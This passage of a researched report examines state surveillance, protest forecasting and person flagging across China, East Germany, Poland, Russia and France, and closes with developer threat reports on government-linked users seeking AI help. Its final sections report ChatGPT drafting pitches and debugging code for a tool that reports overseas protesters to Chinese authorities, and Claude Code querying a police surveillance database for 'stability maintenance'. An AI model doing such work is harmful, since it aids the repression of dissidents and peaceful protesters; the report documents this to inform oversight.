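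The results for public services are mixed. After the first phase, welfare spending per county was about 31 million yuan lower than expected from the comparison, and agricultural spending was about 10 million yuan lower. Education spending showed no clear change. After the cameras arrived, there were 2.4% fewer hospital beds and 4.7% less grain than expected, but no detectable change in the number of school pupils. These are shortfalls in growth, so services did not necessarily shrink.

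Xu argues that city cameras could hardly have affected grain harvests by making welfare more efficient, so the shortfall must reflect a political choice to spend less. But the counties with cameras might also have been urbanising faster and losing farmland, in which case the harvest figures would be weak evidence about repression. The evidence on arrests is more convincing because detentions followed almost identical trends in the two groups of counties before the last wave of cameras.

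### East Germany: fewer prisoners and more hidden harassment

Steinert (2022), in *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment*, found nearly the opposite for East Germany. His theory describes arrests in terms of precision (the share of arrested people who are opponents) and recall (the share of opponents whom the police arrest).

Imagine that the police suspect 100 people, of whom 20 are opponents. A government that wants total control cares most about recall, or catching every opponent, so if it cannot tell who the 20 are, it arrests all 100. A government that wants to avoid mistaken arrests cares most about precision, so it arrests only the five people it is sure are opponents. If both governments then learn exactly who the opponents are, arrests fall from 100 to 20 under the first and rise from five to 20 under the second.

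Steinert classes East Germany with the first government. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about one informant for every 89 citizens in the 1980s. For 1984 to 1988, he compared the number of informants in each county with the number of political prisoners from that county the following year. He also calculated the number of informants per person under investigation, which better reflects how much the Stasi knew about each suspect. On both measures, more informants were associated with fewer prisoners. Moving from low to high infiltration lowered the expected number of political imprisonments by about five.

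Where the Stasi had more informants, it also made more use of what it called decomposition, covert attempts to wreck a dissident's life. Its agents spread rumours, sent forged love letters to spouses, ruined careers, and entered flats to remove objects so that the occupants would feel they were losing control. Several victims killed themselves. A count of prisoners alone would have suggested that repression had eased. However, the link between informants and decomposition is less reliable than the one with imprisonment, and it loses statistical significance in some of Steinert's checks.

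Steinert's study compares counties with each other because the number of informants in each county hardly changed over time. The Stasi sent more informants to places where it expected trouble, which should have biased the result towards more imprisonment, so the true reduction may be larger than the study's estimate. But people in heavily watched counties may have dissented less. Steinert doubts this, since many East Germans learned who had spied on them only after the state collapsed, but he accepts that it could explain part of the reduction.

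He also used differences in West German television reception, which affected how many informants the Stasi placed in a county. The result was the same, but this test works only if television affected political imprisonment solely through the number of informants. That is doubtful for broadcasts from a rival state, even though he adjusted for the number of people the Stasi regarded as dissidents.

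### Secret police and protest

*Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024) examines how surveillance affects protest, using data on 111 non-democratic countries between 1962 and 2010. The researchers recorded whether each country had a secret police force in each year, and measured protest with a scale that combines eight existing databases. Their main models compare each country with itself over time and adjust for worldwide changes from year to year.

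Protest was 0.27 points lower on this scale when a country had a secret police force. That difference is larger than the drop in anti-regime protest in South Africa after the first multiparty elections in 1994. The estimate is less certain when the comparison is limited to years under the same regime, because governments seldom create or abolish a secret police force partway through their rule. The researchers count a force as secret police only if it uses violent methods such as arbitrary arrest, torture or disappearances, so their result combines the effects of information with those of terror.

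Communist Poland is an exception, as Choulis and colleagues acknowledge. In the southern region of Upper Silesia, 49 of 297 municipalities had at least one secret police officer at some point between 1945 and 1989. Each additional officer was associated with an increase of 0.16 standard deviations in protests linked to the Solidarity trade union between 1980 and 1986, after adjusting for lasting differences between municipalities and for the year.

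Sabotage fell by 0.07 standard deviations for each additional officer. Sabotage was measured by how little people produced on the Saturdays between 1975 and 1979 when the state made them do "voluntary" work. These data don't allow adjustment for lasting differences between municipalities, so they are weaker evidence than the protest results.

The police may have gone where they expected protest. A further test therefore relied on Catholic priests whom the secret police had pressed into spying and who helped recruit other informants. The Church decided where priests served, so some places came under heavier surveillance for reasons that had little to do with local unrest. These places also had more protest and less sabotage. The test would be misleading if the priests had affected local politics in some other way during the three decades before the strikes.

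Dissidents' testimonies suggest two reasons for the increase in protest. Surveillance made people angry, and it made everyone a possible informer, which gave people a reason to prove their loyalty to the opposition in public. One dissident went on hunger strike to show that he was not a spy. Sabotage may have fallen because of discipline within the opposition, whose leaders did not want to give the state an excuse for violence.

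### Why the results differ

| Place and period | What increased | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese counties, 1994–2017 (Xu) | Databases, identity checks and cameras | More security spending and detentions, slower growth in some services |
| East German counties, 1984–1988 (Steinert) | Informants | Fewer political prisoners, probably more covert harassment |
| Upper Silesia, 1975–1986 | Secret police officers | More protest, less sabotage |
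| 111 non-democracies, 1962–2010 (Choulis and colleagues) | Presence of a secret police force | Less protest |

Some of these findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. A secret police force could reduce protest, as in the cross-national data, by detaining more activists, as in China. The East German state could hold fewer prisoners and still repress people in other ways.

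China and East Germany do differ on the same kind of outcome, and the worked decision suggests why. Chinese counties were detaining very few activists on record, so the police mostly used better information to find new targets. East Germany already imprisoned people on slight suspicion, so the Stasi could use better information to identify people it had no need to imprison. This explanation fits both cases, but two countries are too few to confirm it, and they also differed in technology and period.

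Differences in how noticeable the surveillance is may explain some of the difference over protest. Polish officers followed people and recruited their acquaintances as informers. In later work on China, Xu (2023) concludes that digital surveillance reduces political participation and can spread quickly with little resistance, because it intrudes so little on daily life. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, likewise treat intrusiveness and people's awareness that the state is trying to control them as the main influences on how the Chinese public reacts. A forecast is even less noticeable, since people in a district may never learn that one exists.

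The Polish and cross-national results could both be right, because they also differ in scale. Having a secret police force might frighten a whole country into protesting less, while adding one officer in a particular town makes its residents angry.

### What this evidence can tell us about event forecasts

Most of these studies measure surveillance in general, so they are indirect evidence about event forecasts. Police use informants and identity checks to learn who their opponents are, which is person flagging. If a forecast gave a 70% chance of protest in a district, the police might close a square, but they wouldn't know from the forecast whose train tickets to cancel.

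Flagging individuals can harm them even if nobody goes to prison. Xu describes how the Venezuelan government distributed software listing several million people who had tried to vote President Hugo Chávez out of office. Researchers found that the earnings of people identified as his opponents fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

The closest evidence on event forecasts concerns protests that governments can foresee without special tools. Xu cites Truex (2019), who found that the Chinese government anticipates events likely to become focal points for protest and represses dissidents beforehand. Knowing when to expect trouble was enough to prompt this repression, but the government also needed to know whom to detain. More accurate forecasts of dates would add most to repression where the police already have a list of people to detain.

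Andirin and colleagues used security alerts, which are also a kind of event forecast, to measure how preventive governments already were. None of these researchers gave some officials better forecasts than others and compared what the two groups did. The worked decision shows why the result of such a comparison could go either way, and the Chinese and East German results suggest that it would depend on how readily the government already arrests people on suspicion.

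## How police and aid agencies have used forecasts

Governments rarely publish what they did with a forecast, so most of the evidence on police use comes from leaked files, court judgments, purchase documents and reporters' interviews. A leaked police list can show that officers detained the people on it, while a purchase document shows what a force wanted to be able to do and a company's brochure shows only what the company hopes to sell.

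### Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most Uyghurs live, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to pick out people for investigation. It combines data from checkpoints, cameras and phones with details that officers enter during home visits. Human Rights Watch obtained the officers' phone app and had a Berlin security company reverse-engineer it. The resulting Human Rights Watch report, *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), found that the app prompted officers to record details as minor as a person's blood type and the colour of their car, and instructed them to investigate people the platform had flagged. Grounds for suspicion included using an unusual amount of electricity, avoiding the front door and seldom talking to neighbours. Much of the platform's logic seemed to consist of simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a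 car registered to someone else.

Each rule amounts to a prediction that a person who behaves this way may cause trouble. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how often these predictions are right. An internal bulletin in the *China Cables* (2019), leaked papers published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, shows how officials acted on them during one week of June 2017 in southern Xinjiang. The platform listed 24,412 suspicious people that week. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to "education and training", meaning the internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

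A second leak, a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, gives reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch analysed it in 2020 and found that the authorities had detained most of them for lawful, non-violent behaviour. The platform had flagged one woman for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. The Chinese government says the camps were vocational centres that helped prevent terrorism. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

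This is the best-documented case of prediction leading to repression, and the prediction consisted entirely of flagging individuals. Officials treated those people as the risk, so the platform did not need to forecast a protest in any town.

### Petitioners and the Moscow metro

Chinese police also try to predict who will travel to Beijing to complain to the central government. Xu's study, discussed in the previous section, described alerts that went out when a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket. Newer software is meant to identify likely travelers before they book. *An Invisible Cage* (2022), by Mozur, Xiao and Liu of the *New York Times*, describes a system that police in Tianjin bought from the camera maker Hikvision. It was designed to score petitioners on how likely they were to go to Beijing, based on their past trips, family and social ties, and personal circumstances.

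The purchase and its purpose are well established because the source is a procurement document. It is not known how accurate the scores were or how many journeys the police stopped because of them. Petitioners behave as if they are being watched. One, Zhang Yuqiao, told the reporters that he turns off his phone, pays in cash and buys tickets to places he does not intend to visit.

Moscow police have used facial recognition both to find people who have already protested and to stop others before they start. The European Court of Human Rights ruled on a case of the first kind in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protest. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000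 roubles for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration.

The Russian government neither confirmed nor denied that it had used facial recognition. The judges inferred that it had from the speed of the identification, the absence of any other explanation and reports of similar cases. They ruled that Russia had violated the protester's rights to private life and free expression, and that using such technology against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society governed by the rule of law. They also held that using it live to locate someone in a crowd required the strongest justification. Russia had left the European human rights system before the judgment, so the ruling did little to restrain Moscow's police, but it still guides courts in the 46 countries that remain.

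Police arrested Glukhin after he had demonstrated, so his arrest involved no forecast. The preventive detentions come closer to forecasting. OVD-Info, a Russian group that records political arrests, collected accounts from activists and journalists whom police stopped in the metro on days when protest seemed likely, such as the Russia Day holiday in June 2022. Officers told some of them that the camera system had recognised them, then held them for a few hours and let them go. In a 2023 investigation that reviewed more than 2,000 court cases, Reuters also found that the cameras had helped police detain critics in advance.

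Here the police needed a date and a list of faces. They could get the date from a calendar or a public call to protest, but the list and the cameras were expensive.

### Protest alerts in democracies

American police forces have bought social media tools for years. *Future Protest Made Risky* (Grill, 2021) cites a 2016 survey in which 89% of US police departments used them in investigations. That figure covers investigations into all kinds of crime, so it does not show how many departments used the tools to look for protests.

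Geofeedia, a company that let police read social media posts sent from a chosen area on a map, wrote a case study about the 2015 unrest in Baltimore, which followed Freddie Gray's death from injuries suffered in police custody. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published it in 2016. By the company's account, officers ran social media photos through facial recognition software, found people with outstanding warrants and arrested them in the crowd. The company also said its tool gave police early warning about school students, some of whom were carrying rocks and bottles. Geofeedia wrote the case study to win customers and had no reason to mention false alarms. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter cut off Geofeedia's access to their data after the ACLU's disclosures.

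Dataminr sends subscribers alerts based on public posts. In 2020 *The Intercept* used police departments' own records to show that police had received alerts with the times and places of protests over the killing of George Floyd. In 2025 it reported, again from police records, that Los Angeles police had received alerts about dozens of protests over Gaza, including some that had not yet taken place. Dataminr describes these as news alerts and denies that they are surveillance. They are mostly alerts about events, and the records contain much more about which alerts officers received than about how they responded. Officers might have closed a road, sent riot police or done nothing.

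The tools can also be much cruder than advertised. Grill describes a study that analyzed the software used by police in Corvallis, Oregon. The software was a keyword search, and its terms had almost nothing to do with what the officers wanted to know. British police interviewed in 2015 mostly relied on commercial marketing software and had no tools built to monitor protest online.

When organisers hide their plans, police may pursue the organisers instead of trying to predict the event. Mushro (2026), in *France’s Protests Reveal Europe’s Expanding Surveillance of Dissent*, recounts how Tsunami Democràtic, a Catalan protest movement, closed roads and an airport in 2019. New users had to scan a member's code to activate its app, which showed each action's location shortly before it began. A system that searches for public announcements would have found very little. Spanish police asked the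 software site GitHub to block the app, and a terrorism investigation ran for nearly five years before collapsing over a procedural error without a conviction.

The research group Citizen Lab later found that at least 65 people connected with Catalan independence had been targeted with spyware. It could not prove who was responsible but reported strong circumstantial evidence of a link to the Spanish authorities. According to press accounts of a closed parliamentary hearing in 2022, Spain's intelligence chief acknowledged that 18 people had been monitored with a judge's approval.

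### France in October 2026

The protests of 17 October 2026 should have been fairly easy to foresee. Students had been demonstrating since 21 September over teacher shortages, decaying school buildings and the algorithm that allocates university places. By 1 October the interior ministry had counted 1,027 affected secondary schools, 222 of them blockaded. Carbonnet (2026) pointed out in *«Défaut de renseignement», «sous-estimation» de la colère sociale, «stratégie de pourrissement»* that calls to protest on the 17th had circulated for more than a month. People even used a public map to mark the roundabouts, toll booths and refineries they meant to target.

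On the day, the yellow vests, a movement that began in 2018 with protests over fuel taxes, joined the students. The ministry counted 550,000 people at 110 marches, according to Mushro. Looting and arson broke out in several cities. RTL's *Je suis responsable de tout* (2026) reports that the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, admitted that police had lost control in some of those cities and offered his resignation, which President Macron refused.

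The Direction nationale du renseignement territorial (DNRT) is a French police intelligence service whose work includes anticipating social unrest. It predicted a far smaller mobilisation than the one that took place on 17 October, according to Intelligence Online's *Après le 17 octobre, la Direction nationale du renseignement territorial* (2026). The prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, conceded in parliament that the intelligence services had not anticipated the size of the protests, as Public Sénat's *Violences du 17 octobre* (2026) records. In Marseille a few days later, Macron spoke of a total lack of anticipation and blamed social media for its part in the mobilisation and the violence, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron admet une absence d'anticipation après les violences du 17 octobre* (2026).

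EMBERS made a similar mistake with the Brazilian demonstrations of March 2015. Announcements give a forecaster the date and place of a protest, but it is much harder to tell from them whether 50,000 people or half a million will come.

A second explanation is more political. *Des policiers contestent l'accusation visant LFI dans les violences* (Nacer, 2026) reports that a senior intelligence officer claimed to have had orders to target La France insoumise (LFI), the left-wing party that the government blamed for some of the violence. Lecornu denied that anyone had used the services for political ends. If the officer is right, the service was watching a political party when it missed the event it was supposed to forecast, but one officer's account is not enough to establish this.

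The government responded with police and software. It announced 70,000 police and gendarmes for the next day of protest, 24 October, after calls to loot had spread online, according to Public Sénat's *Mobilisation du 24 octobre* (2026). Two days earlier, Macron had called in the intelligence services, while the prime minister's office invited party leaders and the mayors of large cities, according to Euronews' *Macron holds emergency security meeting as France braces for fresh wave* (2026).

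Several different tools appeared in the news in October and November, and only one of them was supposed to forecast anything:

- On 21 October Blanvillain (2026), in *Contre les violences urbaines, la police française expérimente une IA*, reported that French police were testing AI to "prevent riots". The national Spanish broadcaster laSexta covered the same subject that evening. The technology gathers social media posts and combines them with official databases to try to predict further clashes, according to laSexta's *¿Puede la IA predecir disturbios?* (2026).
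- Detectives used a tool called Citadel to search large amounts of video for people suspected of looting on the 17th, as Bernard (2026), in *La police utilise Citadel, une IA surpuissante, pour traquer les pilleurs*, reported. This is identification after a crime.
- The DNRT and its Paris counterpart use software from a French company to monitor social media, TikTok in particular, according to Intelligence Online's *Sahar, les grandes oreilles du renseignement intérieur pour surveiller TikTok* (2026).

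The evidence for the forecasting tool is the weakest of the three. It consists of press reports about a trial, which establish less than a contract or a published evaluation would. It is also unclear from the reports whether the tool forecasts events or flags people. According to laSexta's headline, France wants to use the software to record the movements of activists and pressure groups. Software that links social media accounts to official files could both forecast events and flag people, and the police could switch from one use to the other without buying anything new.

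Pressure to forecast better has continued. Intelligence Online's *Du 17 octobre à la présidentielle, Bertrand Chamoulaud, patron d'un renseignement territorial* (2026) reports that Chamoulaud, the head of the DNRT, was still under scrutiny in early December, with a presidential election approaching that could bring unrest.

### The case for forecasting riots

The French case is also a good argument for forecasting, because riots hurt people who have no part in the dispute. The riots of summer 2023, after a police officer shot the teenager Nahel Merzouk, damaged more than 1,000 buildings and caused losses of about €650 million. People who live above a burning shop or work in it have a strong claim to whatever protection an early warning could have given them.

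Better forecasts could also help peaceful marchers. *France en colère* (Nacer, 2026) reports that after the weekend of 17 and 18 October, the government announced that police had taken 2,513 people into custody and that 67 were in prison. Parts of Paris, Lyon, Lille and Nice went under curfew. Even if everyone in custody had been on a march, they would have made up only about one in 220 of the marchers the ministry counted, while a curfew applies to the rest as well. With a better estimate of turnout, the authorities could have agreed routes with the organisers, placed ambulances nearby and warned shopkeepers, and they might have had less reason to resort to such blunt measures.

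Surprise is also dangerous for the police. In RTL's interview *Un effet d'opportunité extraordinaire* (2026), the criminologist Alain Bauer attributed the violence to a threefold underestimation by the security forces and called the number of injured officers unprecedented. Officers who are outnumbered and frightened are more likely to use force badly.

To protect a shopping street, a mayor needs to know the place, the hour, the likely size of the crowd and whether groups are openly calling for looting, but does not need a list of names. The harder objection is that a riot forecast can become a reason to ban a march. An official who has just been blamed for preparing too little will want to prepare for the worst, and if the march is banned and no violence follows, the ban will seem justified. The week after a failure like this one is when officials are most likely to forget the UN Human Rights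 Committee's rule that isolated violence does not make an assembly violent.

### How researchers and companies describe protest

How builders think about protest affects whether their forecasting tool treats a march as a danger. Grill studied this in 53 research papers on predicting civil unrest from social media and similar public data, and in 51 other documents, such as company websites, presentations and news articles. He found 33 of the papers by searching two large computer science databases in August 2019, then added 20 papers published elsewhere that cited the first 33.

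Most of the papers treat unrest as a risk to someone other than the protesters. The national security argument is that protest is a source of violence and instability, and that a forecast lets officials act early. The funders of this research include IARPA, the US Air Force, the Army Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security. The economic argument is that strikes and marches disrupt supply chains and travel. The papers almost never discuss the people who protest or what they might want from such a system.

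Grill also found that many papers never define civil unrest. Their targets range from small peaceful protests to large riots, so the models treat all of it as equally risky, and officials have to decide what needs a response. One paper expresses the hope that prediction will help the police "to completely stop such activity". The problem is partly technical, because a system that scores a correctly predicted vigil the same as a correctly predicted riot gives its users no warning of which is coming.

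The study is limited as evidence because researchers often write what they think funders want to read, and a sentence in a paper does not show that any police force acted on it. The sample is in English, comes mostly from American institutions and ends in 2019. It includes the papers on EMBERS, which also argue that forecasts could help governments address grievances, so not all research in the field is hostile to protest. But Grill's main finding is hard to dismiss, because an omission that recurs in dozens of papers is unlikely to be an accident.

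Companies also use such tools. Grill cites press reports that Walmart had technology to anticipate labour unrest in its stores, and that Whole Foods, a supermarket chain, mapped its shops by their risk of unionising, using variables that included racial diversity and employee loyalty. Although these forecasts are about workplaces, a manager can infer a good deal about each employee from a high score in a shop with 30 staff.

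Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de «précrime» ?*, relays an investigation by *The American Prospect*, according to which Anthropic, the AI developer that makes Claude, worked with an outside risk-detection firm to spot protests against AI in advance. According to the investigation, Anthropic also regularly reports to the police users it considers threatening. A company has ordinary reasons to want advance notice of protests at its offices, and reporting a threat of violence differs from tracking critics. But the account shows that developers who write rules for protest forecasting may also be customers for it.

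Vendors' claims need the most caution. Fivecast, an Australian company that grew out of a government research programme, calls itself an anti-terrorism start-up and lists "protest activity" among the threats its product can identify, according to Grill. Intelligence Online's *IA prédictive* (2026) reports that Redpoint Advisors, an American intelligence firm, launched Rift in late October 2026, a tool the company says can assess the risk of conflict and protest in a country. A launch announcement is evidence of a market, but it gives a buyer no information about the tool's precision or what earlier customers did with the warnings.

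### Who uses forecasts for relief and prevention

The best-known public conflict forecasts have users in governments and the UN. VIEWS has worked with Britain's foreign ministry and the UN's regional commission for Western Asia, and ACLED offers its CAST forecasts to aid workers, analysts and officials. Both systems predict violence by place and do not name individuals. Because the forecasts are public, a defence ministry can download the same file as a food agency, and neither organisation can know everyone who reads them.

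Germany's Federal Foreign Office runs PREVIEW (prediction, visualisation and early warning), a system that combines public data on conflict, politics and economics into maps and risk estimates. Analysts bring these to meetings where several ministries agree which countries need a closer look, and diplomats and regional experts add what they know. This is a sensible way to use an uncertain forecast, but it makes the benefits hard to measure, because if Germany sends a mediator after such a meeting, nobody can say whether it would have done so without the forecast.

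That problem affects nearly all the evidence on early warning. A list of partners shows that people receive a forecast. To show that the forecast did any good, an evaluator would need to know what the partners would have done without it, and whether the violence would then have occurred.

### Kenya's 2013 election

Kenya comes closest to a documented case in which a warning was followed by action and then by peace. After the disputed election of December 2007, more than 1,100 people died and some 600,000 fled their homes. People could see without a statistical model that the next presidential election might also turn violent.

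The Uwiano Platform for Peace, which brought together a government commission, the UN Development Programme and Kenyan peace groups, let anyone report tension by text message. Staff checked the reports and passed them to local peace committees, elders or the police. The platform began operating during Kenya's 2010 constitutional referendum, when the UN Development Programme credited it with averting more than a hundred incidents. For the 2013 election, volunteers also used Uchaguzi, a crisis map built on the Kenyan software Ushahidi, to collect and verify reports from the public. Other groups sent peace messages to phones in towns with a history of violence.

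The forecasts were about places, and much of the response was talking to people. Any violence around the election was on a much smaller scale than before.

It is uncertain how much of this was due to early warning. The figure of a hundred averted incidents comes from an organisation that helped to run the platform, and no one can observe an incident that did not happen. Politics had also changed. Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, whose supporters had fought each other in 2007 and 2008, were now running on the same ticket. A new constitution and a more trusted Supreme Court gave the losing side a legal way to dispute the result. The country was also far from peaceful, as communal clashes had killed hundreds of people in the year before the vote.

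The preparations also limited dissent. Police restricted demonstrations while the Supreme Court considered the election result, and some Kenyan journalists later said they avoided reporting problems with the count for fear of starting a fight. After the court upheld Kenyatta's victory, police shot protesters in Kisumu. A campaign to prevent violence can pressure people to keep quiet, even when nobody on the early-warning team intends it.

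### What prevention might save

Estimates of the savings from preventing conflict are large. *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, puts the return on each dollar spent on prevention at $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence, and at up to $103 in countries with recent violence. The returns are high because wars tend to last and recur, so preventing one also avoids years of lost output. *Pathways for Peace* (2018), by the UN and the World Bank, estimated net savings of $5 billion to $70 billion a year worldwide.

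These figures come from models of how conflicts start, continue and end, combined with assumptions about how well prevention works. The width of the second range shows how much depends on those assumptions. The quality of the forecasts also matters. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), Mueller and Rauh show that outbreaks are hardest to foresee in countries that have been at peace, which are also the countries with the most to lose. They found that the topics covered in newspapers help predict these outbreaks.

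The earlier warning system, with its 114 warnings and 16 correct ones, shows why prevention can pay even when most warnings are false. Suppose mediators visit after every warning and succeed in one out of five places where unrest was really coming. They would prevent about three outbreaks with 114 visits:

16 × 0.2 = 3.2 outbreaks prevented

114 / 3.2 ≈ 36 visits for each outbreak prevented

The visits save money if an outbreak costs more than 36 visits. A riot that burns down a market costs far more than that, but a march that blocks a road for an afternoon probably does not. If mediators succeeded only once in 50 tries, the break-even point would rise to about 356 visits. The success rate of mediation matters as much as the precision of the forecast, but researchers have done much less to measure it.

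The best evidence that early aid works comes from natural disasters. In 2020 the UN sent cash to households in Bangladesh after a flood forecast. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared households that received the money with similar households that did not, and found that recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. A flood forecast a few days ahead is much more reliable than a forecast of violence. Sending aid also has no effect on the flood itself, whereas armed groups in a conflict may steal the aid or treat it as taking sides. The result therefore supports paying early once a warning is credible, but it does not show that conflict warnings are credible enough.

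### Warnings that nobody acted on

In January 1994 General Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled UN headquarters in New York about an informant inside a militia. The informant had been ordered to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, and he believed the purpose was to kill them. Dallaire planned to seize the militia's weapons, but headquarters told him not to. The genocide began three months later and killed about 800,000 people. The warning was very specific, and the registration it described was itself a form of person flagging.

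Warnings based on satellite images did not prevent mass killing in Sudan. The Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale University, which uses such images to follow the war, warned for more than a year of mass killing if the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) took the city of El Fasher. In June 2024, the UN Security Council demanded that the RSF end its siege. The RSF captured the city in October 2025 and killed large numbers of civilians.

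Governments have also ignored warnings of violence at home. After a crowd stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when about 140 police officers reported being assaulted, the Government Accountability Office reviewed ten federal agencies. The office reported in 2023 that all ten had identified potential threats beforehand, but that some had not fully processed the information or shared it. After the attack, the Department of Homeland Security announced plans for a system to monitor social media for signs of unrest, as Grill notes, although the agencies had already had many such signs.

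A more accurate forecast would probably have changed little in these cases. Either the willingness to act was missing or, in Washington, nobody had the job of putting the reports together. An AI assistant could help with the second problem because it is good at condensing hundreds of reports into a page, but it cannot make the Security Council agree to send troops.

### Lists of people did most of the documented harm

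The table sorts the police cases by what the authorities predicted or identified.

| Case | Event or person | What the authorities did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | Person | Interned thousands of people in one week | Leaked official papers |
| Petitioners in Tianjin | Person | Bought software to score likely travellers | Procurement document |
| Moscow, Glukhin | Person, after the protest | Arrested and fined him | Court judgment |
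| Moscow, preventive detentions | Person, on dates already known | Held people for a few hours | Detainees' accounts, court files |
| Baltimore, Geofeedia | Both | Arrested people in the crowd | Company's case study |
| US cities, Dataminr | Mostly event | Received alerts; later action often unclear | Police records |
| Catalonia | Person | Surveillance with spyware | Technical analysis, press accounts of official testimony |
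| France, before 17 October 2026 | Event | Underestimated the turnout | Officials' admissions |

Nearly all victims of the documented repression were targeted by flagging individuals, and most of them were in Xinjiang. None of these cases shows a statistical forecast of an event leading by itself to mass arrests. When police needed to know the date of a protest, as in Moscow, they could learn it without a model.

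This pattern may partly reflect how repression is recorded. A detained person can tell a lawyer or a journalist, and a leaked list has names on it. If police close a square because of a forecast, the people who would have gathered there may never find out why, and no one will count them as victims. Event forecasts have probably contributed to more repression than the records show, mostly by helping police decide when to use a list they already had. In Zimbabwe in 2011, for example, the authorities knew about a march in advance and arrested its organisers.

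## What government-linked users have asked of AI assistants, and how assistants respond

Police forces rarely disclose what they ask an AI assistant, but the company that runs it can examine the conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic ban accounts that break their rules and publish some of the cases, which show what officials and contractors wanted and sometimes what the assistant gave them. Researchers have also sent assistants fixed sets of requests and counted how often the assistants complied.

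### Sales pitches for a protest monitor

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Their users wrote in Chinese, apparently typed their requests by hand and kept mainland office hours. They wanted help with a product called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant, which was supposed to collect posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms. According to its sales material, one purpose was to find online calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China and report them to the Chinese authorities. EMBERS had already used the same basic method of searching for public announcements of protests.

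ChatGPT wrote detailed descriptions of the tool that read like sales pitches. Users also had it proofread claims that the findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. One user had it debug and modify code that seemed designed to run the tool. Others had it translate and analyse screenshots, some of which announced protests for Uyghur rights in Western cities.

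OpenAI saw no sign that the tool ran on its models. The model named most often in the code was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. OpenAI could not verify the descriptions of the tool or find out whether anyone had used the code. The sales pitches are better evidence of what the seller thought Chinese security services would pay for than of what any embassy received.

### A probe, a travel warning and a petition

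OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes three further requests. One user asked for promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan six platforms for what the user called extremist speech, and for ethnic, religious and political content. The user had ChatGPT work only on the documents, not on any monitoring. OpenAI could not verify that any Chinese government body had used the probe.

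A second user, probably connected to a government body, asked for help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk, a category the proposal did not define. The user asked for a general proposal, not help building the tool, so OpenAI could not tell what technology the user had in mind or whether any government body had used such a system.

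This proposal described its tool as early warning, but the tool would have flagged individuals, much like the software that police in Tianjin bought to score petitioners. Humanitarian projects also use the phrase "early warning", so a developer cannot tell safe requests from dangerous ones by their wording.

The third user asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the organisers' identities. OpenAI does not say that the model refused, so ChatGPT might have named the organisers if their names had been easy to find, for example in a local newspaper.

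OpenAI calls these cases a "limited snapshot" and says they looked like the work of individuals rather than of whole institutions adopting ChatGPT.

### Requests about protests in 2026

The requests closest to unrest forecasting appear in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026). Users who probably worked from China asked for public-opinion risk assessments about protests, petitioning, crowd movements in Shanghai and incidents involving the police. OpenAI cites these requests as a clue that the users were linked to China's public security system, although it could not establish which institution they worked for. It does not report how ChatGPT answered, so the case is evidence that people in such jobs want these assessments, but not that an assistant provides them.

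The same users asked for an outline of a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store them and send risk notifications. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas on how to collect it.

OpenAI's full report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes a second group of accounts, whose users probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li who republishes footage of protests in China. But the users also had it extract usernames and format data for worksheets, as thousands of ordinary office workers do.

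When an assistant refuses a request, the work may continue anyway. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, and OpenAI found a hashtag from that report in use online. Other reports the user asked ChatGPT to edit described hundreds of staff harassing dissidents, and monitoring and profiling done with locally run open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm which models the police had used.

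In most of OpenAI's surveillance cases, users wanted help writing a proposal, fixing code or editing a report, and any monitoring apparently took place elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the people OpenAI bans increasingly use several AI models. Each developer sees only its own part of the work, which can look harmless. That part can also be the developer's only way to learn about the rest. OpenAI, for example, discovered the scale of the harassment from status reports that a user wanted edited.

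### When the assistant does the monitoring

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has a chapter on surveillance cases from January to July 2026, and in several of them Claude did much of the monitoring itself. The most relevant case consists of three linked operations that Anthropic ties to Chinese municipal police and state security. All three worked on "stability maintenance", the official Chinese term for suppressing unrest and dissent.

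In the first, a cyber police unit used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, to extract material through a web browser, query a government surveillance database and produce daily reports for supervisors on politically sensitive incidents.

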